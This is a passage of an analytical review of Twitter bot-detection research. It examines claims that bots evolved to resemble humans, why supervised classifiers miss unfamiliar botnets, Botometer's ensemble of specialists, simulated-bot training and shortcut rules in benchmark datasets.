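| Job-offer bots, second group | 118 |
| Fake followers | 58 |

The Rome and Amazon bots are closer to the genuine accounts than to any group of older bots. But the Talnts bots, the largest group of social spambots, are very close to the malicious-link spammers and to the second group of job-offer bots. They have about a nineteenth as many tweets as the genuine accounts.

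I wouldn't put much weight on one feature, especially this one, because the averages hide the differences within each group and the totals depend partly on how each team collected its tweets. The Talnts accounts were young, so they had less time to post, and their daily rate might look more human. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat the social spambots as one human-like group. The older bots don't form one group either, since the two sets of job-offer bots differ by a factor of more than 100.

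### Did the timing of bots' posts become human?

The best-known evidence that bots changed over time comes from *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019), which studied accounts that discussed both the 2016 US presidential election and the 2018 midterms. Ferrara, a co-author, summarised the work in *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019). After cleaning, the data covered 245,000 accounts, with 8.3 million tweets in 2016 and 660,000 in 2018.

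The researchers compared the time between consecutive tweets. In 2016 the distribution for bots was clearly different from the one for people, especially between ten minutes and three hours, where bots posted at a higher rate. By 2018 statistical tests detected no difference between the two distributions. The sentiment that bots expressed about candidates had also moved closer to that of human users.

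The study followed the same accounts for two years, so it is better evidence of change than a comparison between bots from unrelated datasets. *Automation*, a literature review from the Social Science Research Council, cites it and Cresci's survey as "abundant evidence" that bots have evolved.

#### The labels came from a classifier

The study's weakness is its labels. The researchers ran Botometer on the accounts and counted the 12.6% with high scores as bots. Botometer's features include the time between an account's tweets, so accounts with unusual timing were more likely to be labelled bots, and bots with human-like timing were more likely to be labelled human.

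This circularity limits what the result can show about detection. The bot group contained only accounts that Botometer had recognised as bots. If these accounts had the same timing as people in 2018, they must have differed from people in other features, or Botometer would not have given them high scores. Bots that had become human-like in every feature would have been in the human group, where the study could not find them. The result is therefore compatible with the resemblance claim but can't confirm it. If anything, it is an example of a supervised classifier catching bots despite their human-like timing.

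Some of the supposed bots were probably people as well. Botometer's predecessor mislabelled about 8% of the genuine accounts in the 2017 experiment. If Botometer had the same error rate on genuine accounts here and caught nine bots out of ten, about 60% of the bot group would have been human. The real error rates may have been quite different. Mislabelling also can't easily explain the change between the two elections, since each account had the same label in both years.

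#### Other explanations for the change

How the researchers collected tweets might explain part of this result. They used 23 search terms in 2016 and only five keywords in 2018. The average account contributed 34 tweets in 2016 and fewer than three in 2018. If the gaps between tweets were measured using only the collected tweets, as seems likely, a sparse collection would blur the differences in timing. For example, a bot that tweets every 20 minutes would appear to tweet about every three hours if only one in ten of its tweets contained a keyword.

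Twitter's enforcement could have had a similar effect. In the larger 2018 dataset from which these accounts came, about 40,000 accounts were already inactive when the researchers tried to score them, and Twitter had suspended 99.4% of those. If the suspended accounts included the most conspicuous bots, the bots left to study in 2018 would have looked more human even if none had changed its behaviour.

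Neither explanation rules out a real change. Operators had good reason to vary the timing of their bots' posts, and doing so takes little effort. But the study doesn't show how much of the difference between the two years came from better bots and how much from the data.

#### A year of midterm tweets

A longer study had mixed results. *Down the bot hole* (Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano, 2020) examined 943,000 accounts that tweeted about the 2018 midterms between December 2017 and December 2018. Its labels also came from Botometer, which classified about 20% of the accounts as bots.

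The number of tweets by bots rose and fell with the number by humans from week to week, with correlations above 0.97 for original tweets, retweets and replies. Luceri and colleagues took this as a sign that the bots were built to mimic human activity. But both groups were discussing the same election and would have posted more when there was more news. Retweets also made up 81% of the bots' posts, and a bot that automatically retweets people posts more whenever they do.

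A correlation also ignores differences in scale. If one group posts exactly three times as much as another every week, the correlation between them is 1. Here, the average bot posted about three times as much as the average human account over the year, 218 tweets compared with 70.

About 19,000 hyperactive bots, roughly a tenth of the total, raised this average by posting around three-quarters of all the bots' tweets. By subtraction, the other bots averaged some 60 to 70 tweets each, about the same as the average human account. The comparison is not quite fair because the human average includes hyperactive people, but it suggests that a typical bot in this study posted far fewer than 218 tweets.

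Bots also differed from people in their place in the retweet network. Luceri and colleagues repeatedly removed the accounts with the fewest connections until only a densely connected core remained, and found that bots, particularly hyperactive ones, were concentrated there. The labels may have influenced this finding too, because Botometer uses features of an account's retweet network.

### Similar language, overlapping profiles

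Researchers at Stony Brook University and the University of Pennsylvania studied language instead of timing. They used over three million tweets from 3,000 social bots and 3,000 genuine accounts to estimate 17 human attributes for each account, including age, gender, personality and emotions. According to Stony Brook University's *Don’t be Fooled*, individual bots appeared human, but as a group they were suspiciously similar to one another.

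Such bots would do very well in a test based on distance. If they all sit near the middle of the human range, they are closer to the average person than many real people are. But the resemblance claim also requires comparing them with older bots, which this test does not do.

In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues plotted the bots and humans in each of 11 datasets. They described each account by 20 features from its profile, such as its follower count, how fast it gained followers and how many digits its name contained, then reduced these features to two dimensions. In five of the datasets, bots and humans formed clearly separate clusters.

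To quantify the separation, they went back to the full set of 20 features and gave each account the label that was more common among its nine nearest neighbours. The more often these labels matched the real ones, the better separated the dataset was. We could adapt this method to test whether newer bots are closer to humans than to older bots, by pooling all three groups and counting how many of each newer bot's neighbours were human.

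Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues described five datasets as less separable, one made up of bots that tweeted about stocks and four that people had labelled by hand. The 2017 dataset is among the remaining six, so it was either one of the five clear cases or the only one in between. Even a clear separation would not show that the social spambots are easy to separate from human accounts, because the dataset also contains traditional spambots and fake followers, which could account for much of the separation.

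The stock-market bots are better evidence that bots resemble human accounts. Researchers had labelled them by how similar their timelines were, so the labels did not depend on the profile features in the plots. On those features, the bots overlapped considerably with the human accounts. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues thought this was because a method that examines accounts one at a time cannot capture coordination.

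But accounts that overlap in a plot can still be distinguishable. Two of the hand-labelled datasets were among the hardest for classifiers trained on other data. One of them consisted of accounts that had retweeted in Italian in June 2018, well into Cresci's third wave. When Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on these two datasets alone, using the same kind of profile features, the AUC was 0.84 for one and 0.87 for the other. This means that a classifier trained on the right kind of examples, and scoring accounts one at a time, gave a random bot a higher score than a random human about 85% of the time.

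## Why do classifiers miss kinds of bot they were not trained on?

A supervised classifier can learn only the differences between bots and people that appear in its training examples. If those examples lack a certain kind of bot, the classifier may label such bots human even if they look nothing like people. This is the main alternative to the explanation that newer bots resemble human accounts.

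Echeverría and colleagues tested how well a classifier recognises unfamiliar kinds of bot by removing one kind at a time from the training data. On average, it recognised 57.5% of the removed bots. It recognised almost none of the Talnts bots, which are social spambots, but it did equally badly on two groups of old-fashioned spammers. When they added 32 Talnts bots to the training data, the classifier recognised 95% of the rest.

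### How a classifier can overlook an obvious bot

Fake followers follow many accounts but have few followers themselves, so the ratio of the two numbers separates nearly all of them from people. If a classifier is trained only on people and fake followers, a training algorithm that selects the most useful features will choose this ratio early, and adding other features will improve accuracy on the training data only slightly.

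A job-offer bot that tweets one vacancy after another might have 300 followers and follow 300 accounts. The classifier would label it human because that ratio is normal, although a person would recognise it as a bot within seconds. Posting the same sentence a thousand times would not raise the bot's score, because none of the decision trees tests for repetition.

The example also suggests why the errors tend to be bots classified as human. Such a classifier labels an account a bot if it has certain giveaways and human if it lacks them. A new kind of bot usually lacks the old giveaways, so it gets a low bot score rather than one in the middle.

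The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a bot matches people in every feature, extra examples won't help, because any rule that catches the bot will catch people too. If the classifier just lacked examples, adding them should raise recall without causing many more false alarms.

### Leaving out one kind of bot at a time

Echeverría and colleagues described each account by 30 features, such as its follower count, the length of its username and the average edit distance between its tweets. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it is close to zero for a bot that repeats itself. They left out the follower network because Twitter's limits on data requests made it slow to collect.

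In a conventional first test, they trained five standard algorithms on 70% of about 105,000 bot and 105,000 human accounts and tested them on the other 30%. The best was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It labelled 97.8% of the test accounts correctly. But every kind of bot in the test was also in the training data, and three large collections supplied 90,000 of the bots, so the smaller groups hardly affected the result.

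For a more balanced test, the researchers took 500 random bots from each group that had more than 500, and as many humans as bots in total. Accuracy on a random split fell to 93.9%. They then ran their leave-one-botnet-out test with each group in turn as the target, repeating it 100 times per group with new random samples. Across 13 groups, recall averaged 57.5%. The paper compares this with 94.3% accuracy for classifiers whose training data included the target group.

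The two averages probably don't measure the same thing. According to the paper, the 94.3% is also accuracy on the target group alone, but it barely changes from group to group, even for groups that later proved hard to learn. It looks more like accuracy on all the test accounts, including humans. In a later experiment in the paper, which allows a cleaner comparison, average recall works out at 58% with no examples of the target group and 92% with 256 examples, so the drop is real and nearly as large as the gap between the two averages.

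| Group of bots | Accuracy of a classifier trained on this group and humans only | Recall when the group was held out |
|---|---|---|
| Bursty Bots | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Fake followers from one shop | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| Fake followers from all three shops | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot | 96.4% | 84.8% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| Star Wars bots | 99.8% | 62.0% |
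| Rome bots | 97.4% | 49.2% |
| Malicious-link spammers | 94.6% | 2.2% |
| Job-offer bots, second group | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| Talnts bots | 99.5% | 0.7% |

The Star Wars bots tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. The table omits a honeypot collection and two groups of bots that attacked journalists in August 2017. Recall on these three groups was 39%, 78% and 90%, but the paper labels the groups inconsistently, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which group.

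#### Neither the bots' generation nor their resemblance to people explains the misses

The classifier's worst results were on one group of social spambots and two groups of traditional ones. The malicious-link spammers opened their accounts in 2009 on average and the Talnts bots in 2014, yet recall was about 2% or less for both. The Rome bots, which BotOrNot and the human judges mostly missed in 2017, did not fare especially well here, since the classifier caught about half of them without any examples. (The paper's prose swaps the descriptions of the Rome and Talnts bots, but only the Talnts group had more than 3,000 accounts.)

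How closely bots resemble people doesn't predict the results either. The middle column of the table shows how accurately a classifier separated each group from humans when it trained on that group. Accuracy was 99.5% or more for four groups: the Star Wars bots, the Bursty Bots, the job-offer bots and the Talnts bots. When these groups were held out of training, recall was 62%, 98%, 2% and 0.7% respectively.

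A classifier that judged accounts one at a time, using 30 fairly simple features, could distinguish people from the Talnts bots, which the 2017 benchmark of detection programs left out. If half of the accounts in the classifier's test were human, it mislabelled at most about 1% of the accounts. So the failure on the held-out Talnts bots came from a lack of training examples, not from a lack of differences between the bots and people.

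A classifier can miss bots that share a trait with the bots it was trained on. The Talnts bots tweeted about as often as the malicious-link spammers and the second group of job-offer bots. When the Talnts bots were held out, the classifier was trained on both of those groups but still found fewer than one Talnts bot in a hundred.

#### Some of the good results were easier than they look

One of the 30 features is the number of seconds between an account's creation and its latest tweet. Echeverría and colleagues note that it can detect bots that tweet immediately after they are created and then stop, as the Bursty Bots did. One of the researchers had helped discover the Bursty Bots, so the team already knew about them when it chose the features, even though it removed them from the training data.

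The two groups of fake followers also seem to share accounts. The paper lists 33, 64 and 624 fake followers from the three shops, which add up to 721, the size of the combined group. So when the researchers held out either large group, many of its accounts were probably still in the training data as part of the other group. Without these two groups, the average recall falls from 57.5% to 52%.

#### A shortcut through the account number

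The features included each account's ID number. Twitter's ID numbers rise with the date of creation, so if an operator makes a thousand accounts in one week, their IDs all fall in a narrow range. A classifier can learn that range from a few examples. It would then find the rest of the batch very accurately without learning anything about how the accounts behave, and it would miss the same operator's next batch.

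Echeverría and colleagues mention that the Star Wars bots share a range of ID numbers, but they don't report which features their classifier relied on. The high accuracies in the middle column may therefore overstate how well the bots can be detected from their behaviour. Retraining the classifier without ID number and account age would be a simple check.

### How many examples does a classifier need?

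In a further experiment, Echeverría and colleagues moved a few bots at a time from the target group into the training data. After each step they retrained the classifier and tested it on the target bots that remained. They ran the procedure 50 times for each group, moving different bots each time.

| Group of bots | Recall with no examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
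| Talnts bots | 0.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Job-offer bots, second group | 4.0% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rome bots | 64.9% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| Malicious-link spammers | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 64.2% | 67.3% | 74.2% | 95.3% |

The starting values differ from those in the previous table because this experiment used a single sample of the data. The difference is largest for the Rome bots, whose recall also varied a good deal between samples in the earlier test.

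For some groups, the remedy takes only a few labelled examples. Labelling 32 of the 357,000 Star Wars bots would apparently be enough to find nearly all the others. Eight examples were enough to catch most of the Talnts bots.

The classifier needed many more examples to learn to detect the malicious-link spammers. It still missed half of them with 32 examples and almost a fifth with 256. This is probably because the group was not a single botnet. Chao Yang and colleagues had collected these accounts because they posted links to malicious sites, regardless of who ran them. The Talnts bots resemble one another, so one example helps a classifier recognize the rest, but an example of a malicious-link spammer may only help it recognize accounts run by the same operator.

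"A kind of bot" can mean either a batch that one operator made in one way or a collection of accounts that do the same sort of harm. A classifier quickly learns to recognize a batch, but what it learned may be of little use once the operator makes a new one.

The experiment measured only recall, so a classifier could in principle have reached these figures by also labelling more humans as bots. This is unlikely to matter much for the Talnts and job-offer bots, because classifiers trained on each group alone mislabelled very few humans or bots.

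### Why did Botometer recognise the social spambots in 2018?

Echeverría and colleagues also checked up to 1,000 accounts from each group with Botometer, the successor to BotOrNot. It gave bot scores above 0.5 to 92% of the Rome bots, 99% of the Talnts bots and 94% of the Amazon bots. In the 2017 experiment, BotOrNot had labelled only 21% of the Rome bots as bots. The social spambots seem to have become easy to detect within about a year.

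The obvious explanation is that Botometer had trained on them. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues report that its training data first included the 2017 dataset in the third version, which went online on 11 May 2018.

Echeverría and colleagues published their paper in 2018 and give no date for the lookups, so they could have used either the second version or the third. Judging by the scores, they probably used the third. Apart from the two groups of job-offer bots, eight of the groups that belong to the 2017 dataset or make up its fake followers had more than one surviving account. In each of the eight, at least 92% of the accounts scored above 0.5. The share was 98% in the second group of job-offer bots and 66% in the first.

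The scores were much lower for most groups outside that dataset. Only 28% of the honeypot bots, 8% of the accounts that DeBot had flagged and 3% of the Bursty Bots scored above 0.5. The shares were higher for the bots that attacked the two journalists, at 59% and 83%.

The high scores for the social spambots are therefore not evidence that Botometer could recognise an unfamiliar kind of bot, since a random forest usually does very well on the accounts it trained on. The scores do show that a classifier that judges each account separately could tell these bots from people once it had trained on examples of them, even though Botometer's predecessor had missed most of the Rome bots.

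### Each kind of bot has its own giveaways

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, on the Botometer team, investigated why classifiers generalise so poorly. They trained random forests on one dataset and ran them on others. Humans usually got low scores whichever dataset they came from. Bots got high scores from a forest trained on their own dataset, but lower scores, closer to those of humans, from a forest trained on a different one.

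This asymmetry fits the earlier example. People's accounts vary in roughly the same way in each dataset, so a classifier trained on one large group of people can recognise others. But training on fake followers does little to help it recognise job-offer bots.

The team then compared the three main types of bot in the 2017 dataset. They trained decision trees to separate each type from the other two and ranked the features by how much they helped. The most useful feature for each type was different:

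- for traditional spambots, how much the frequency of adjectives varied between tweets
- for social spambots, the irregularity of a measure of emotional intensity in the tweets
- for fake followers, the highest ratio of accounts followed to followers

Among the five best features for each type, traditional spambots shared two with fake followers and one with social spambots, while social spambots and fake followers shared none.

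These rankings are only indirect evidence about detection. They show which features distinguish one type of bot from other bots, and those features may not distinguish it from people. A feature on which all bots differ from people in the same way would be ideal for a detector, but it wouldn't appear in any of the rankings.

In a second, more direct demonstration, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues took the two most informative features for bots caught by honeypots and fitted a straight line that separated these bots well from humans. The same line failed to separate bots from humans among the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. Botometer uses far more features, about 1,200, but the result shows that a rule can work on one set of bots and fail on another.

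### An ensemble of specialists

If each type of bot has its own giveaways, one remedy is to train a separate classifier for each type. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues built such a system, called the ensemble of specialised classifiers, and made it the basis of Botometer version 4.

The ensemble keeps the old Botometer classifier, a random forest trained on all the humans and bots. It adds specialist forests for simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and a remaining category called "others". Each specialist is trained on one type of bot and an equal number of humans, drawn from all the datasets.

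Every forest scores the account. Let *s*₀ be the score from the general classifier and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the scores from the specialists. A low *s*₀ is a sign of a human, so the system turns it round and looks for the largest of these values:

1 − *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

The account's bot score is the score from the forest with the largest value, after a final rescaling. Suppose an account scores 0.3 on the general classifier, 0.2 on the spam specialist, 0.9 on the fake-follower specialist, and lower on the other specialists. The values to compare are 0.7 (1 − 0.3), 0.2 and 0.9, so the account's score before rescaling is the fake-follower specialist's 0.9. If that specialist's score had been only 0.6, the general classifier's value of 0.7 would have been the largest, and the account's score would have been 0.3.

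Training a separate random forest on each type of bot can help detect unfamiliar bots, because a new type may share a telltale feature with an old one. In a forest trained on all bots together, only some of the trees may use that feature, and the others outvote them. In the forest trained on the old type, most trees will use it. This design does not help with a bot that shares no telltale feature with any earlier type.

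#### How much did it improve?

Across six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% with the previous version of Botometer to 84% with the ensemble. Precision rose from 52% to 64%, and the F-measure from 47% to 73%.

These averages overstate performance. Two of the six datasets included self-declared bots that were also in the ensemble's training data. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and report that the ensemble still beat the old version on both datasets after they removed it. Another dataset contained only 27 bots but counted as much towards the average as one with 7,102.

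They also pooled the test accounts and removed duplicates, leaving 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans. On this set, recall rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. The F-measure rose from 73% to 77%, a far smaller gain than the average suggests. This result is also biased, because about three-quarters of the pooled bots came from the dataset of bots that tweeted about stocks.

From the pooled figures, we can also calculate that the ensemble wrongly flagged 39% of the humans in the test. With a recall of 86%, it caught about 8,110 bots. Since its precision was 70%, those bots were 70% of the accounts it flagged, which makes about 11,590 flagged accounts, including some 3,480 humans. By the same calculation, the old version flagged about 35% of the humans. Part of the ensemble's extra recall on this set therefore came from flagging more accounts of both kinds, as expected when any one specialist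 can overrule the rest.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the choice of data, and warn that anyone could pick examples that make a given method look bad. Picking examples that favor the method is just as easy.

#### Learning a new type

The ensemble also needs fewer new labels. To add a type of bot, the team can train one more specialist without retraining the existing ones.

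They tested this with the hand-labelled accounts from Varol and colleagues, which they had kept out of the original training data. They added these accounts 50 at a time, up to 800, and calculated the F-measure on the rest. The ensemble improved faster than the old Botometer, which had to retrain on all the data.

The old version was slow to adapt because it already had over 67,000 training examples, so 50 new accounts barely change the splits in its decision trees. A new specialist has no earlier examples, so the same 50 accounts strongly affect what it learns.

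In Echeverría and colleagues' experiment, 32 Talnts bots may have been enough partly because the researchers had limited every other group to 500 accounts, so the new examples made up a larger share of the training data. Adding a few dozen bots to a very large, unbalanced collection probably wouldn't have the same effect.

### Retraining works after somebody has found the bots

Retraining is the usual response to a new type of bot, and good evidence shows that it works. Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues trained Botometer models on increasingly large datasets and found that accuracy on the older datasets remained high. The biggest gain came from adding pornographic bots, which had very few tweets and realistic profiles. With the new data and features, the AUC in cross-validation rose from 0.95 to 0.97.

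Botometer was first trained on the Rome bots five years after the election in which they were used, too late to detect them during the campaign. A classifier that recognises these accounts is still useful for studying old data and for catching bots built in the same way.

Researchers have to suspect that a new type of bot exists, and then label examples of it, before they can train a classifier to detect it. An existing classifier is of little help with this if it labels nearly all of the new bots human. For the Rome bots, researchers had to compare the accounts' timelines.

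#### Old examples and features go out of date

Besides adding new data, developers need to check whether old labels still fit. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues examined 332 accounts labelled "human" that scored low on the old Botometer but high on the ensemble. Three-quarters came from the 2011 honeypot dataset. The team inspected 50 of the 332 and found that most no longer fitted the label. Some had been inactive for years, and others now spread spam or were controlled by third-party applications. The team dropped the honeypot dataset for the public version of the ensemble.

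Classifiers can also lose features when a platform stops supplying the data behind them. In 2018, the Botometer team added several features meant to catch accounts used in information operations. One compared an account's stated time zone with those of its followers, since an American account whose followers are mostly on Moscow time would be suspicious. Others used the language settings of an account and its contacts. By 2020, Twitter no longer supplied the time zone and language data, and the team had to test a version of Botometer without those features.

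#### Detectors designed for unfamiliar bots

Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for retraining by choosing features more carefully. In *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022) repeated the leave-one-botnet-out test on 20 datasets. They used 33 features of an account's behaviour and the reactions to it, along with the text of its tweets. They left out features such as username length, which may identify one botnet and mislead the classifier about others, and their list has no ID number either. Their system, a combination of neural networks, detected unfamiliar bots better on average than both Botometer and Echeverría and colleagues' model.

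Classifiers that learn from the links between accounts, as well as from account features, have the same problem. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) evaluates such detectors by dividing one dataset into ten communities, training them on one community at a time and testing them on the others. Supervised detectors did poorly outside the community they had trained on. Detectors that first learned general patterns from the network without labels did better.

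*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent improvement. The researchers trained classifiers on 13 older datasets and tested them on two later ones. One of these, Fox-2023, contains bots that write with language models. On Fox-2023, four conventional classifiers that used only profile data had a macro-F1 (the average of the F-measures for bots and for humans) of 23% to 36%.

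Their own method first uses a language model to turn each account into a standard written description, which summarises its posts by theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. A smaller language model then learns to classify these descriptions. During training, a second program is trained to predict which dataset each account came from, and the method adjusts the classifier to make this prediction harder. This is meant to discard patterns that only identify a dataset and keep those that separate bots from people in every dataset. Another step brings together accounts with the same label from different datasets.

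The method correctly labelled 96.4% of the accounts in Fox-2023 and 79.8% in TwiBot-2020, the other test dataset. A supervised classifier can evidently do well on some bots that are newer than anything in its training data. Why this one does is less clear, because the paper gives two results on Fox-2023 for what appears to be the same method without the two extra training steps. The macro-F1 is 70% in one comparison and 89% in another. If the higher figure is right, most of the improvement came from the written descriptions and the language model that read them.

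### Training on simulated bots

A more ambitious idea is to simulate future bots and train detectors on them before real operators build them. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) generated artificial sequences of tweets, replies and retweets and altered them over thousands of rounds, keeping the versions that best matched human behaviour as a group. A leading detector flagged 21% of these simulated bots and 20% of the humans, so its labels barely distinguished the two.

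This showed that the detector was vulnerable, but Cresci and colleagues did not train a better one. They noticed that the simulated bots' actions were too irregular, since people tend to favour certain actions, and suggested that future detectors could check for this irregularity.

In *CALEB*, Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali (2022) trained a classifier on simulated bots. They started with the 2011 honeypot dataset and used two neural networks, one to generate new accounts and the other to tell them from real ones. They trained random forests with and without the artificial accounts and tested the forests on three datasets from 2017 and 2018.

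| Test dataset | Accuracy without simulated accounts | Accuracy with simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled by Gilani and colleagues, 2017 | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| Accounts labelled by Varol and colleagues, 2017 | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Accounts that tweeted about stocks, 2018 | 57.1% | 62.8% |

Dialektakis and colleagues describe the last result as a boost of almost 10%, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 5.7 percentage points. About 53% of the accounts in the stock dataset are bots, so labelling every account a bot would have been about 53% accurate. A standard technique that makes close copies of existing examples also raised accuracy on this dataset, to 59.5%, but slightly lowered it on the other two.

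The small gains are not surprising, because the simulated accounts were variations on bots from 2011. The networks could not learn from them how a bot that promotes stocks would behave seven years later.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) reports a similar experiment with posts written by a language model. A detector trained with these posts did better on unfamiliar communities and datasets than one trained on the original data alone. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the larger number and greater variety of bot posts in the training data.

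## What do high benchmark scores measure, and how should a detector be tested?

A benchmark is a labelled dataset that many researchers use to compare their detectors. One of the most widely used is the 2017 dataset, which contains social spambots, older bots and 3,474 genuine accounts. The best published detector, a neural network, labels almost all of these accounts correctly. But in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) labelled 98% of them correctly with a single rule that classes an account as human if it has tweeted the word "earthquake" and as a bot if it hasn't. Labelling every account a bot would have been correct for 76% of them.

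The question works because of where the genuine accounts came from. The 2017 paper describes them as random Twitter users who had answered a question from the team. Hays and colleagues looked some of them up and found that these users had tweeted the word "earthquake", and an automated account had then replied to ask about their situation. Cresci's team later confirmed that the accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through social media.

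A different question also reaches 98%. It appears to be about likes, since Hays and colleagues warn in their conclusion against discarding accounts "because they have not liked enough tweets". This rule is harder to dismiss because fake followers and spammers have little reason to like anything, so it may reflect a real difference in behaviour. But an operator could defeat it by making each bot like a few dozen tweets, and it would mislabel people who read Twitter without liking anything.

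A high benchmark score can mean that a detector distinguishes bots from people, or only that it has learned which collection each account came from. Testing on a random split can't distinguish these two cases, because the training and test accounts share their collection's quirks.

### Simple rules in eleven datasets

Hays and colleagues looked for such rules in 11 benchmarks. They found 58 papers that each used at least one of these benchmarks. They trained decision trees that apply at most four tests in a row, and compared each tree's score with the highest published score on the same dataset. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each tree only the kinds of features that the best published detector had used.

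The last column of the table shows the accuracy of giving every account the more common label, calculated from the number of bots and humans in each dataset.

| Dataset | Questions in a row | Accuracy of the simple rule | Best published accuracy | Same label for every account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | 1 | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterms | 1 | 97% | 98% | 84% |
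| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| Honeypot bots, 2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 54% |
| PAN 2019, largely a mixture of older datasets | 2 | 92% | 95% | 50% |
| Fake followers, 2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| Accounts labelled by Gilani and colleagues, 2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported as mislabelled | 3 | 80% | 81% | 73% |
| Accounts that tweeted about stocks, 2018 | 3 | 80% | none found | 53% |
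| Malicious-link spammers, 2013 | 4 | 96% | 99% | 91% |
| Accounts that retweeted in Italian, 2018 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 51% |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. In the dataset of malicious-link spammers, labeling every account human is 91% accurate. The simple rule's F-measure on that dataset was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the best detector. The gap shrank to 3% when Hays and colleagues used equal numbers of bots and humans.

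The simple rule did worst on the Italian retweeters. The best detector on that dataset used the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have. But the people who labelled the dataset had also looked for suspicious retweet timing, so the detector's score may partly reflect their labelling method.

The one-question rule for TwiBot-20 classifies an account by whether it was verified, meaning it had Twitter's badge for prominent users. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users and collected the accounts around them. They automatically labelled every verified account human and paid annotators to judge the rest.

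Therefore, no verified account in TwiBot-20 is labelled a bot, so a rule that labels every unverified account a bot has a recall of 100%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 80%, so its specificity must be about 60%. This means that about 60% of the humans were verified, and the rule mislabels the other 40%. Very few ordinary Twitter users were verified, so the rule would have labelled almost all of them bots.

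In the honeypot dataset, account creation date goes a long way towards separating bots from humans. The researchers collected spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and very few of the bots they caught were more than a month old when collection began. A rule that treats newer accounts as bots suits that dataset, but makes no sense on a platform that people kept joining for years afterwards.

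### Are bots easy to detect, or are the datasets too simple?

If a few questions were enough to separate bots from people in general, a classifier trained on one dataset should do well on the others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each dataset and tested it on each of the rest, using four counts that nearly all the datasets included: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists to which other users had added the account. Most forests did no better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The results were similar when they used every feature that two datasets shared.

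They then trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. Balanced accuracy was 0.55 on TwiBot-20 and between 0.52 and 0.57 on five other datasets. It was much higher on the 2017 dataset (0.84), the 2015 fake followers (0.83) and the midterm accounts (0.77).

Hays and colleagues attribute the good results to datasets that share accounts or used similar collection and labelling methods. The 2017 dataset includes the 3,351 fake followers from the 2015 dataset and 1,000 malicious-link spammers from the 2013 dataset, which together make up about 40% of its bots. Leaving out the 2017 dataset therefore still left many of its bots in the training data, so the 0.84 is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects unfamiliar bots.

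Poor transfer could also come simply from a lack of examples, as in the leave-one-botnet-out tests, however carefully researchers collected the data.

To separate the two explanations, Hays and colleagues trained shallow decision trees to predict which dataset an account came from, among accounts of the same type. A tree with just one question distinguished two sets of fake followers with 97% accuracy. For spammers from seven datasets, balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for random guessing. The trees could also partly identify the source of human accounts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43 across six datasets, compared with 0.17 for random guessing.

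The result for humans matters most. Different batches of bots have different operators, so we would expect them to differ even if the data were collected perfectly. The human accounts have no common operator, and they differ because researchers looked for people in different places.

#### The reply from the datasets' creators

Cresci and colleagues objected strongly in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Four of the six authors had worked on the 2017 dataset and the other two on Botometer. The paper argues that it is unfair to compare a trivial classifier trained for one dataset with a general-purpose detector. It also calls the "verified" rule leakage, because the dataset's creators had used verification to select and label the accounts.

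The complaint about leakage is correct, but it supports the case against the benchmark, because any detector that receives the verification badge as a feature can exploit the same leak. The complaint about unfairness would be stronger if the table had compared the simple rules with Botometer, but it compared them with the best published score for each dataset, none of which was Botometer's. Hays and colleagues also say that they do not propose the simple rules as useful detectors.

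A more persuasive objection is that biased bot datasets are unavoidable. Bots in one botnet share a creator and a purpose, so they will have something in common however researchers collect them. A representative dataset would require a random sample of all bots, and nobody has a list to draw it from. This explains why simple rules can single out a batch of bots, but it does not explain the earthquake rule or the verified rule, which depend on how researchers chose the humans.

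Cresci and colleagues are also right that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers. Methods that look for coordination between accounts may fail in different ways, and the benchmark results provide little evidence about them.

### What happens to the 2017 results?

The earthquake rule weakens the 2017 experiment's baseline of genuine accounts. People who tweet an English word about a disaster and then answer a stranger's question are probably more active and more willing to talk than average users. The experiment's contributors and BotOrNot each labelled about 92% of these people correctly, but they might have done better or worse on a random sample. The same doubt applies to every comparison between the social spambots and the genuine accounts, including those of suspension rates and tweet counts.

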